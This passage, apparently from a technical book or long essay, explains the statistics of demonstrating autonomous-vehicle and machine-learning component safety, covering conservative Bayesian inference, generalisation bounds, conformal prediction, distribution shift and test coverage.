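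The theorem also covers tests in which people die, which must be much longer. With the 90 per cent prior and Zhao and colleagues' value of 10<sup>−15</sup> for *p<sub>l</sub>*, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, and two deaths raise it to about 3 billion. Waymo's 271 million miles, with two fatal crashes, would fall far short even for an assessor with this very favourable prior. The requirement rises so much because, under what is now the least favourable prior, a car that meets its goal is as safe as any car can be, with one death in 10<sup>15</sup> miles, so a death is strong evidence that the car does not meet the goal. If the assessor could justify a floor of one death in 10<sup>11</sup> miles instead, the requirement after one death would fall by more than half, to about 710 million miles, but no road test could measure that floor.

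Which prior is most cautious also depends on the question. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the prior that gives the least confidence in a bound differs from the prior that gives the highest expected failure rate. An assessor who uses the worst-case prior for one question to answer the other gets a result that is too optimistic.

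### A new release or a new city

The 2020 paper extends the theorem to a new release of the car or a move to a new city. The assessor also states a probability φ that the new release is at least as safe as the old one, or that the new city is no more dangerous than the last. Suppose the old release has driven the 69 million miles without a death. If φ is 1, those miles count in full and the new release needs no more. If φ is 0.99, it needs about 19 million miles of its own, which would take about five weeks at Waymo's recent pace. If φ is 0.8, it needs about 170 million, which would take about ten months.

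The last figure is more than twice what the old release needed from scratch because the assessor started with a stronger belief about the old release. The assessor gave it a 90 per cent probability of being a hundred times safer than human drivers, but has said only that the new release is probably no worse than the old one.

Evidence from an old setting also has diminishing value. In a more modest example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle has passed 200 test scenarios in a new setting, and the assessor wants to know whether it fails in fewer than one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 passes from the old setting raises confidence from 84 to 90 per cent, and further passes from that setting would hardly raise it more. The example uses φ = 0.9 because adverse scenarios make up 9 per cent of the new setting and 14 per cent of the old. The lower share is a reason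 to expect the new setting to be easier, but the choice of 0.9 is still a judgement.

### Records that merge two kinds of failure

The braking car can fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking unnecessarily, and a log that records only "failure" does not show which happened. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) prove that CBI does not allow for this missing detail, even though it always takes the least favourable prior.

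Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that repeatedly decides whether to let a car make its planned movement or to intervene. The monitor can fail by missing a hazard or by raising a false alarm. The assessor starts out 90 per cent sure that the probabilities of these two failures add up to at most 1.09 × 10<sup>−10</sup> per decision, and certain that neither is below 10<sup>−15</sup>. They derive four theorems, which cover records that do and do not state the type of failure, and two versions of the belief about the lowest possible failure rates.

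All four give the same result until the monitor first fails, and then they differ. Suppose the monitor has made about 9 × 10<sup>11</sup> correct decisions, which supports some bound on its failure rate with 95 per cent confidence, and then fails once. Restoring that confidence takes about 10<sup>13</sup> further correct decisions if the log records the type of failure, but only about a thousandth of that if the log merges the types. At ten decisions a second, the first would take roughly 30,000 years and the second about 30. If the assessor can justify a minimum only for the two probabilities combined, no number of further correct decisions would restore the confidence when the detailed log is used.

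The reason is that a detailed log allows a more damaging interpretation of the failure. Suppose the failure was a false alarm. A monitor might meet its overall target while almost never raising false alarms, because nearly all of its few failures are missed hazards. Such a monitor would be very unlikely to produce the failure in the log, so the failure counts heavily against the belief that the target has been met. In a merged log, this monitor is indistinguishable from any other with the same total failure rate, and one failure is much less surprising. The method considers every prior that fits the stated beliefs, but it treats the merged log as all the evidence.

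If the log records two failures without their types, the assessor can calculate the confidence for two misses, for two false alarms and for one of each, and use the lowest result. Recording the types would avoid the problem but is difficult, because when the car brakes and no accident follows, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking. Salako and Muhammad assume that these reconstructions are right.

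### Tests that are not independent

So far we have counted every test as a separate piece of evidence. But ten camera images of the same pedestrian, taken within one second in the same light, are not ten separate tests of the detector. If the detector finds the pedestrian in the first image, it will probably do so in the next.

In the extreme case of positive correlation, every test has the same outcome as the first, so a million passes give no more evidence than one. Suppose the assessor who is 90 per cent sure that a component is perfect also gives a 5 per cent probability to the tests being positively correlated, to an unknown degree. The least favourable prior puts that 5 per cent on the extreme case, where further passes cannot reduce it. Confidence then never exceeds 0.9 / 0.95, or 94.7 per cent, so no number of passes can raise it to 95 per cent.

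The effect is stronger for components that cannot be perfect. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give an example in which such a component passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, they can be 99 per cent confident that the component fails less than once in about 21,000 uses. If the assessor instead gives a probability of just 0.35 per cent to positive correlation between the tests, the bound weakens to one failure in ten uses.

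For these components, further passes can eventually *reduce* confidence. A component with a small but real failure rate is less likely to pass every test as the number of tests grows, but tests that were all easy, or a marking program that overlooks failures, would explain a perfect record of any length. A few failures can therefore help in the long run because they rule out perfect correlation between test results, although the component then needs many more passes.

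This is a worst case, and Salako and Zhao also find situations where assuming independence does little harm. An assessor can reduce the problem with evidence that the tests were varied and correctly marked. That evidence has to come from examining how the engineers chose and marked the tests, because the number of passes cannot provide it.

### Releasing a system in stages

Developers who cannot show that a system is safe enough for a lifetime of use may still be able to show that it is safe enough for a few months. They can then operate a small fleet for a limited period and, if nothing goes wrong, use that record to justify a somewhat larger fleet or a longer period. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses CBI to give this common practice a mathematical basis.

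For the assessor who is 90 per cent sure that the car causes at most one death in 9 billion miles, the least favourable prior gives about a 90 per cent chance that the first 10 million miles pass without a death. If they do, the chance is 97 per cent for the next 10 million miles and still 92 per cent for the next 100 million. The assessor who started with no useful opinion could give only an even chance of another 10 million miles without a death.

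Rushby and colleagues describe airliners in the same way. A new type may make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, far too few to predict the hundreds of millions of flights that a successful type will make. Certifiers need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, and the flights in those months then provide evidence for the next six.

The first stage is the weak point because it rests entirely on the prior. A car that kills someone every 10 million miles on average, about nine times the national rate, has a 37 per cent chance of completing the first 10 million miles without a death and moving on to a larger fleet. Staging limits how far such a car drives before its record shows that it is unsafe, but the people on the road during the early stages bear the risk that the assessor was wrong.

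### Where the prior comes from

CBI fixes a fault in the usual Bayesian calculation, because assessors don't have to invent beliefs to make the mathematics work. Its conclusion follows from the stated beliefs and the model of the tests, so the doubt is whether those beliefs are justified, especially the value of θ. In the table for road vehicles, raising θ from 80 to 90 per cent reduces the required driving by 75 million miles, so an assessor needs good grounds for choosing between the two values.

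Salako and Muhammad recommend using formal methods to turn expert judgement into probabilities, as American nuclear regulators have done, and repeating the calculation with other defensible values. These methods let others inspect the judgement, but they can't supply evidence that the experts lack.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be as safe as intended. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a company's track record, eight successes out of eight would justify a 90 per cent probability that the ninth system will succeed too. But someone must first establish that the eight were successes. The fleet of any one of them would have to drive about 27.5 billion miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that the system causes at most one death in 9 billion miles. That is a hundred times the distance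 that the prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

This circularity is much easier to avoid when the goal is modest. Zhao and colleagues also consider vehicles for farms and industrial sites, with a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and a required limit of one in 1,000. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure that a vehicle meets the goal needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles instead of about 3,000. To support that prior, each of the eight earlier systems would need to have driven only 30,000 miles without a failure, which a manufacturer could arrange.

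## What learning theory guarantees about unseen inputs

One objection to the thesis that passed tests do not entail correct behaviour on untested inputs comes from statistical learning theory, the mathematics of learning from samples. The theory consists largely of theorems about *generalisation*, which is how well a learned component performs on inputs outside its training data. Some of these theorems apply to any neural network, without requiring an assessor's prior or a definition of a pedestrian in pixels. If one of them covers the pedestrian detector, engineers seem to have a formal justification for trusting it.

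### Testing on held-out images

Suppose the engineers finish the detector and then draw *n* new images at random from the operational distribution, which describes how often each kind of image occurs in real use. People label the images, and the engineers count how many the detector gets wrong. Its true error rate is the share it would get wrong over the whole distribution. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the observed rate is far from the true one:

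P(|observed rate − true rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e<sup>−2*n*ε²</sup>

If the engineers accept a probability δ of being misled, they need

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. Estimating the error rate to within 0.01 takes about 18,400 images, and estimating it to within 0.001 takes about 1.84 million. Each further decimal place multiplies the number of images by 100. Under the rule of three, it multiplies the number of trials only by ten, because that rule assumes a test without failures. Hoeffding's inequality also covers error rates near 50 per cent, where results vary most.

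The inequality holds for every detector and every distribution of images, provided that the labels are correct, the test images are drawn independently from the distribution of real use (the i.i.d. assumption), and the engineers fixed the detector before they saw any results from the test images. It is easy to break the last condition without noticing.

### Reusing the test images

A team rarely tests only one detector. If it trains *T* detectors and then tests them all on the same images, some will score well by luck, so it needs more images to make all *T* estimates accurate at once. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the number as ln(2*T*/δ) / (2ε²), where ε is the allowed error in each estimate and δ is the allowed probability that any estimate is off by more than ε. For 1,000 detectors, with ε = 0.01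 and δ = 0.05, that is about 53,000 images, less than three times as many as for one detector.

Usually, though, the team looks at one detector's score before it builds the next. The later detectors then depend on the test images, and the formula no longer applies. In an extreme example, a team has 10,000 useless detectors, each of whose answers for each image was fixed by a coin toss. On 18,400 test images they all score close to 50 per cent, some slightly above and some below. The team reverses every answer of the detectors that scored below 50 per cent, then lets all 10,000 vote. The majority will be right on about 72 per cent of the test images but still only 50 per cent of new ones, even though the team used only the 10,000 scores and trained nothing on the test images.

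*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) compares the two situations in general. If *k* detectors are chosen independently of the *n* test images, the error in the estimates is on the order of √(log *k* / *n*). If the detectors are chosen using earlier scores, the error can reach the order of √(*k*/*n*). The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that this second bound guarantees nothing once there are as many detectors as test images.

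Using a fresh set of test images for every detector would restore the guarantee, but testing 1,000 successive detectors would then take 53 million images. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues developed a method that needs fewer images in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). It limits how much each reported score reveals about the test images.

Reusing a test set often does less damage than the theory allows. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* cites replication studies in which popular benchmarks still supported progress after years of reuse, and attributes this to the similarity of the models. If 1,000 detectors make mostly the same mistakes, the best test score among them probably owes less to luck than the best score among 1,000 unrelated detectors. SMIRK's developers took a more reliable precaution by leaving the final test to engineers from another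 company. This precaution would stop working if a detector failed the test and its developers retrained it until it passed on the same images.

### Bounds for a whole class of networks

Engineers usually have more training images than test images and would like a guarantee from the training images too. They cannot use the training error to estimate the true error, because training selects weights that make the training error small. Learning theorists therefore bound the gap between the two errors simultaneously for every function in a class, such as all the functions a network could compute with different weights. If the gap is small for every function in the class, it is small for the one training selects.

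Leslie Valiant described this kind of learning as *probably approximately correct* (PAC). With probability at least 1 − δ ("probably"), the selected function's error is within ε of the lowest in the class ("approximately"). Shaw, writing about generative AI, concludes that assurance on this basis is limited to probabilistic claims.

For a finite class, the formula for *T* detectors applies, with *T* as the number of functions in the class. If each of the 7.5 million weights in SMIRK's detector is stored in 32 bits, the weights have 2<sup>240,000,000</sup> possible settings, a number whose natural logarithm is about 166 million. With a million training images, the guaranteed gap between training error and true error is then √(166/2), or about 900 per cent. No error rate can exceed 100 per cent, so the bound is *vacuous*, meaning it is true but rules nothing out. Bringing the gap below 100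 per cent would take about 83 million images, and reducing it to 1 per cent would take about 830 billion.

This count is too pessimistic if many settings of the weights compute the same function. An alternative measure is the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest *m* for which some set of *m* inputs can be labeled yes or no in all 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible ways by functions in the class. For example, the rules of the form "yes if the image is brighter than *t*" have VC dimension 1, because no value of *t* gives a yes for one image and a no for a brighter one.

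*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that networks of ReLUs with *W* weights in *L* layers can have a VC dimension on the order of *W* × *L* × log *W*. For a network of SMIRK's size, that is tens of billions, ignoring constant factors. A bound based on this figure is useless unless there are even more training images. Much smaller networks have the same problem. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) notes that 72 units in the first layer are enough to make such bounds vacuous on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

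### Networks trained on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that no bound of this type can work for such networks. They replaced all the training labels of the CIFAR-10 photographs with random ones and trained standard networks without changing any settings. One network with 1.6 million weights learned the true labels perfectly and classified 86 per cent of the test images correctly. It also learned the random labels perfectly, but then classified only 10 per cent of the test images correctly, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Training on the random labels took longer by only a small factor. The networks could also fit labels attached to images of pure noise.

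A bound that depends only on the network's design and the number of images is the same whether the labels are true or random. With random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy was 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must allow for a gap that large. The same bound applies with the true labels, where the actual gap was 14 points. A useful bound must therefore also depend on the data or the trained weights. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the simplicity of these networks' class of functions cannot explain why they generalise well, because the class is not simple.

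### PAC-Bayes bounds

*PAC-Bayes* bounds do take account of the weights. Before looking at the data, engineers fix a probability distribution *P* over all possible weights. Researchers call *P* a prior, but unlike an assessor's prior it need not express anybody's beliefs, and the theorem holds however arbitrary it is. After training, the engineers choose a second distribution *Q*, typically centred on the weights they found. The guarantee concerns a network that draws its weights afresh from *Q* for every image. In a form given by García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ

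true error ≤ training error + √( (KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(2√*n*/δ)) / (2*n*) )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(*Q*‖*P*) measures how far *Q* is from *P*. It tends to be small if training moved the weights only a little. It also tends to be small if the network still works after large random changes to its weights, because *Q* can then be broad.

Dziugaite and Roy used this approach in 2017 to compute the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training images. On a two-class version of MNIST, their upper bounds on the error rate were 16 to 22 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Held-out images gave a bound of about 3 per cent.

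The method still does poorly on harder images. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 90 per cent errors, the best bound García-Pérez and colleagues obtained was 74 per cent, for a network with fewer than 10,000 weights. Choosing *P* with part of the training data gives much better bounds, but they observe that on CIFAR-10 this amounts to an ordinary split into training and test images. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) adds that many published bounds apply to a randomised or compressed version of the network and may not hold for the original, so a carmaker would want a bound for the exact network it installs.

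### The best bounds of 2025 and 2026

*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) bounds the error of an unmodified network using a second network, the surrogate, whose error has a good bound. The original network can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the surrogate's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. Measuring the disagreement requires only unlabelled images, which are easy to obtain.

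In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtain tighter bounds by dividing the training images into five parts and training a network on four of them. This first network's last hidden layer turns each image into a list of numbers, which they treat as a point in space. They classify each image in the fifth part by the labels of its nearest neighbours among the other four. The bound adds the rate at which the neighbours give the wrong label, the rate at which the first network disagrees with the neighbours, and the rate at which it disagrees with the final network, which is trained on all five parts. Each rate includes an allowance for sampling error.

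The table compares bounds for networks trained on CIFAR-10, at 95 per cent confidence or more. The last row applies Hoeffding's inequality to the 10,000 labelled test images and the network of Göring and colleagues:

| Method | Error on test images | Guaranteed maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights (Bazinet and colleagues) | 5.8% | 3.8 × 10<sup>21</sup>% |
| Division of the input space into regions (Bazinet and colleagues) | 5.8% | 90.6% |
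| Surrogate with a PAC-Bayes bound (Bazinet and colleagues) | 5.8% | 28.1% |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset (Bazinet and colleagues) | 5.8% | 17.4% |
| Nearest neighbours (Göring and colleagues) | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Held-out test | 4.3% | 5.7% |

The simplest method gives by far the best guarantee, provided that nobody used the test images to choose the network. The next two best methods also rely on held-out data. Bazinet and colleagues explain that the surrogate trained on a random subset does well because they can test it on the images outside that subset. The proof by Göring and colleagues uses held-out images throughout.

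Göring and colleagues obtain a guarantee much closer to the measured error by using networks that other researchers had already trained on different data. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, they guarantee an error rate of at most 23.1 per cent, and the measured rate is 20.9 per cent. This guarantee covers the nearest-neighbour rule, not the network's own answers.

Bounds can also improve as networks grow. A model that fits into a short file belongs to a small class, however many weights it has. *Requential Coding* (2026) uses a new compression method to compute bounds for language models trained on the same 2 billion tokens (pieces of text), and the larger models get better bounds. Such bounds help to explain why large networks generalise at all, and they are useful where labelled images are too scarce to hold any back for testing. But engineers assessing a pedestrian detector learn more from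 a plain test. Göring and colleagues warn that their guarantee does not certify robustness or overall safety in use.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The bounds so far describe a component after training. The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, rules out a guarantee before training that a learning algorithm will find a good detector no matter which inputs actually contain pedestrians.

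Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal, but the example works equally well for a crude sensor that reports whether an object is tall, whether it moves and whether it is warm. There are eight possible combinations, and 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 ways to divide them into pedestrians and other things. Suppose the training data settle six of the eight. Four possible truths remain, and the learned component gives some answer for each of the two unseen combinations:

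| Unseen object | Component's answer | Truth A | Truth B | Truth C | Truth D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tall, moving, cold | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Tall, moving, warm | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Errors | | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

On average over the four possible truths, the component gets one of the two objects wrong. Any other pair of answers would have the same average. More generally, the theorem shows that if every possible truth has equal weight, every learning algorithm has an expected error of one half on unseen inputs.

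Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. If so, engineers who always pick the detector with the worst score on held-out images have as much formal justification as those who pick the one with the best score.

The dispute is mainly about the equal weights. Critics objected that these weights describe a world in which learning is impossible. An assessor who accepted them would still expect a detector to get the next new image wrong with probability one half, even after it had got 18,400 in a row right. Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers other weights has to justify them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the burden of justification lies with Wolpert, because he gives no good reason for equal weights or for assigning probabilities to possible truths at all.

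They keep a weaker claim, which doesn't require assigning weights to the possible situations. For any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. They compare this to the part of Hume's argument about induction that concerns pure reasoning.

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that standard learning algorithms can still be justified, because they take two inputs, the data and a *model*, meaning a class of candidate functions. Engineers choose this class when they design the network. Theorists can then prove that, given enough data, an algorithm does nearly as well as the best function in the class. The paper calls this a justification relative to the model, and denies that any model has an absolute justification.

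That reading is consistent with the PAC theorems, but it gives the makers of the braking car little to rely on. The best function in the class may still be a poor detector, for instance if the camera records too little detail at night. The classical bounds also require billions of images for a large network. A held-out test avoids both problems because it measures the detector that training produced. Such a test is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, since it gives no assurance beforehand that training will produce a good detector.

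### Conformal prediction

An error rate does not indicate how far the braking program can rely on the output for the current image. *Conformal prediction* seems to provide this by replacing each output with a set of possible answers that contains the correct one a chosen fraction of the time.

Suppose the network estimates a pedestrian's distance. Engineers collect 999 further images with known distances, record how far off the network is on each, and sort these errors by size. If the 900th smallest error is 1.5 metres, the system reports "between 18.5 and 21.5 metres" instead of "20 metres". If all the images are independent draws from the same distribution, the next image's error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90 per cent probability of being among the 900 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true distance. A poor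 network produces wide intervals, but they have the same 90 per cent probability of containing the true distance.

*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) calls this property *marginal coverage* and stresses that it is an average over all the data. Suppose one image in ten comes from night driving, and the intervals contain the true distance in 95 per cent of daytime images and 45 per cent of night-time images. The average is 90 per cent, so the guarantee holds even though the intervals are wrong for most night-time images. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns of this kind of systematic failure in subgroups. It adds that the 90 per cent also averages over which images the engineers happened to collect, so an unlucky set can make the intervals wrong for nearly all future inputs.

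The braking program needs *conditional coverage*, a 90 per cent guarantee for the specific image it is processing. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that exact guarantees of this kind are impossible without assumptions about the distribution. The engineers will almost never have collected an image identical to the current one, so their data place no limit on how wrong the network could be on it. A method that guaranteed coverage for every image under any distribution would have to allow for the worst case everywhere. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) notes that this makes the expected length of the prediction interval infinite for almost every input. The system could then report only that there is a pedestrian at some distance. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the same impossibility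 in a different way.

Engineers can get guarantees for large groups. If they collect 999 night-time images and calculate a separate interval from those, the 90 per cent guarantee holds for night driving as a whole. But they have to think of the group in advance and find enough images of it, and the 90 per cent is again an average over the group, so the figure for people in dark clothes on unlit roads may be much lower.

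Conformal prediction also doesn't determine which action to take. When a car uses it to detect pedestrians, the prediction set for a difficult image may contain both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". That set is certain to include the correct answer, but the car must still either brake or drive on, and either action can cause a death.

### A guarantee with a condition

Learning theory does contain formal guarantees, so the objection is correct on that point. Each positive result above is a deduction as rigorous as the calculation of the car's stopping distance, but its conclusion is conditional. If the engineers' images and the future images are independent draws from one distribution, then with a stated probability the detector's average error over that distribution is below a stated bound, or its sets contain the truth with a stated average frequency.

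A bound on the average error does not guarantee an acceptable output for every input. The theorems also assume, without proving it, that future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. Engineers who collect a million images between May and September can estimate the detector's error rate on such images very precisely. To apply that estimate in January, they need a reason to believe that January's images come from the same distribution, and collecting more summer images will not give them one.

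## Whether the tests resemble real use

The rule of three and the theorems of learning theory both assume that the test inputs contain the same kinds of situation as the road, in the same proportions. The rarer failures must be, the more closely this assumption has to hold. Let *d* be the *total variation distance* between the test distribution and the operational distribution, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any one set of inputs. The error rate in use is at most the error rate under the test distribution plus *d*. For a detector that is allowed to miss 7 per cent of pedestrians, a mismatch of 0.01 raises the worst case only to 8 per cent. If the car must fail less than once in a million emergencies, the same mismatch could make the failure rate ten thousand times too high. To support that claim from test results alone, engineers would have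 to show that the two distributions agree to within one part in a million, which would require knowing how often situations that nobody has recorded occur on the road.

### Rare situations

Suppose there are 10,000 types of hazard, such as a pedestrian in a bear costume or a mattress sliding off a lorry, and each type occurs once in 100 million miles on average. Hardly any driver will ever meet a given type, but drivers will meet a hazard of some type about once every 10,000 miles, which many people drive in a year.

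A test fleet that drives 10 million miles will meet such hazards about 1,000 times. The chance that it never meets a particular type is e<sup>−0.1</sup>, or 90 per cent, so about 9,000 types remain unseen. Suppose the car fails whenever it meets a new type, and engineers then repair that failure perfectly. After 10 million miles and some 950 repairs, it still fails about once in 11,000 miles:

| Miles driven | Types never seen | Average distance between new types |
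|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 90% | 11,000 miles |
| 100 million | 37% | 27,000 miles |
| 271 million | 7% | 150,000 miles |
| 1 billion | 0.005% | 220 million miles |

A fleet as large as Waymo's, with its 271 million miles, does much better, but only because the example is generous. If there are instead 1 million types of hazard, each occurring once in 10 billion miles, the car still meets a hazard about once in 10,000 miles. After 271 million miles, the fleet has seen fewer than 3 per cent of the types, and repairing those perfectly has increased the average distance between failures from 10,000 miles to 10,275.

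Koopman (2018), in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*, warns that real roads may be more like the second example. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, rare types are so numerous that together they make up a large share of all encounters. In that case, developers who drive until the car fails, fix the fault and resume driving may never make the car acceptably safe. Koopman concludes that a car also has to detect when it encounters something new, and stay safe while it can't determine how to respond.

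Engineers can estimate the probability that the next hazard will be of a new type, using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. They divide the number of types that appear exactly once in the log by the total number of encounters. In the first example, the log from 10 million miles has about 1,000 encounters, and about 905 types appear in it once, so the estimate is 90 per cent, which is correct. But someone has to decide which encounters belong to the same type, such as whether a dinosaur costume and a bear costume are the same hazard, and the estimate holds only if future roads resemble past ones.

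A hazard the car has never met won't necessarily cause a failure. A detector may well find the person in the bear costume the first time. After the first 10 million miles, a car that handles nine out of ten new types of hazard fails about once every 110,000 miles, compared with once every 11,000 if it fails on all of them. Waymo's overall crash record suggests that its cars handle many hazards they have never met. Engineers can measure this ability by checking how the car handled its first encounter with each type in the log. However, the more common types tend to appear first, and there is no guarantee that the car will handle the rarer ones as well.

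### A changing world

Sometimes real use differs from the tests only in how often each situation occurs. Suppose a detector misses 2 per cent of pedestrians by day and 20 per cent at night. If 5 per cent of the pedestrians in the test images appear at night, its miss rate on the test is 2.9 per cent. In a northern city in December, 35 per cent of pedestrians may be out after dark, which would raise the miss rate to 8.3 per cent. Engineers who know the new mix can calculate this figure from the original test results.

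That calculation fails if the miss rate at night also changes, for instance because people wear darker coats in winter. It also fails for anything new. Images taken before electric scooters became common cannot show how well a detector finds people riding them. The cars may also change their own surroundings. If pedestrians learn that driverless cars always stop, some may step out more boldly than anyone did during the tests.

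Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, write that a test set can also fail to represent real use because it is biased or unbalanced, or because it contains too few of the scenarios in which an error would be dangerous. They add that current standards require data that approximate the real world but give no practical guidance on how to collect such data.

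One proposal is to look for inputs that the component handles badly, and to call a test set good if it exposes such weaknesses, so measured performance should fall at first. In trials on a network that recognises stop signs and another that finds railway tracks, performance fell on both enlarged test sets. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it makes the failure rate on the test harder to interpret, because images chosen for their difficulty are not a fair sample of real use. Engineers therefore need one set of images for finding faults and another for estimating how often the component fails.

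### Successive video frames

Successive images of the same pedestrian are not independent tests, and a pedestrian who is in view for five seconds appears in 50 of them. Statisticians describe the similarity of the outcomes within such a group by a correlation ρ. It is 0 if the detector's success in one image of a pedestrian tells us nothing about the others, and 1 if it finds the pedestrian either in all the images or in none. A group of *m* images is then worth roughly

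*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent images. With ρ = 0.9, the 50 images are worth about 1.1. Engineers might hope to get the 18,400 independent images that Hoeffding's inequality requires for an accuracy of 0.01 from 368 pedestrians with 50 images each, but at this correlation they need about 16,600 pedestrians.

Correlation between errors also matters on the road. If a detector misses 7 per cent of pedestrians in each image and the misses are independent, it will miss the same pedestrian in five consecutive images about once in 600,000 sequences. If the misses have a lasting cause, such as a black coat against a dark hedge, this can happen in close to 7 per cent of sequences. A car moving at 15 metres per second travels 7.5 metres during those five images.

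Engineers can also make a test set too easy by collecting images from one drive and splitting them at random into training and test sets. Nearly every test image will have a close copy in the training set, so a network that has memorised the drive will score well. SMIRK's developers avoided this by putting all images of the same human figure in the same set. Even images from different cars can share a cause of failure, since a low sun produces glare in west-facing cameras across a city on the same evening.

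### What "covered" means

Engineers cannot test everything, so they have looked for ways to show that a test set leaves out nothing important. A *coverage measure* divides something into parts and counts how many the tests reach.

Early proposals measured how much of the network the tests exercised. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate. Tests cannot find a bug in a line of code they never run, but neurons don't have separate tasks as lines of code do, because each neuron contributes to many outputs. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated tests to raise neuron coverage and found that higher coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural images (*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*). *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could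 Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) had already argued that the apparent success of such measures came from the search for adversarial inputs, which are constructed to fool a network, rather than from coverage. Neuron coverage is now mainly of historical interest as evidence of safety.

*Situation coverage* divides up the surroundings instead. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, apply it to the ways a car's camera can deteriorate. They propose that experts select the relevant factors from a published list of 30 and give each a few possible states. A lens, for example, can have no significant scratches, tolerable scratches, or scratches bad enough to impair detection. Each combination of states is a cell in a grid. The detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing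 from 50 metres away in every cell, and engineers can use the grid to see which conditions they have not yet considered.

This is more useful than a vague instruction to test in "varying conditions", but the number of cells grows fast with each added factor. Shahbeigi and colleagues sort the factors into five groups and build a separate grid for each, with 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 cells. None of these 252 cells combines a scratched lens with low light, because scratches and light belong to different groups. A single grid for all five groups would have about 81 million cells.

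One remedy is to require only that the tests include every combination of states for any two conditions, or for any three. Sahu and Carlan use a measure of this kind, *k-projection coverage*. With 20 conditions of three states each, there are about 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 pairs of states, and one image covers 190 of those pairs. A detector that fails only when three conditions occur together can still pass a test that covers only pairs. The recommended images can also be hard to find. Sahu and Carlan mention one that is sunny, with snow and a rainbow.

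A cell counts as covered once it contains a single test. One image of a pedestrian at dusk covers "pedestrian, dusk", although the next pedestrian may be wearing different clothes. Shahbeigi and colleagues point out that the list of camera factors also leaves out corner cases, such as reflections that create a ghostly copy of an object. The list has no entry for wheelchair users because it describes the camera rather than the people in front of it, so a detector can miss every wheelchair user even when the grid is completely covered.

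### Weighting situations by risk

Engineers can concentrate on the situations that matter most instead of filling every cell. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) does this for pedestrian detection. A language model suggested risky conditions, and Hüger reviewed the list and kept six that a computer could recognise from simple signals. Each condition has a weight that reflects how serious a miss would be, how often the condition occurs, how hard the pedestrian is to detect and how likely people are to trust the detector too much. The weights range from 0.05 for motion blur to 0.23 for pedestrians who may be hidden by vehicles. An image's score is the sum of the weights of its conditions.

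Hüger selected the 200 highest-scoring images from a set of 1,000. Of these, 98.5 per cent met at least one listed condition and showed at least one pedestrian the detector missed, compared with 34 per cent of a random sample of 200 images. An engineer with time to study only 200 images would learn much more about the listed risks from the highest-scoring ones.

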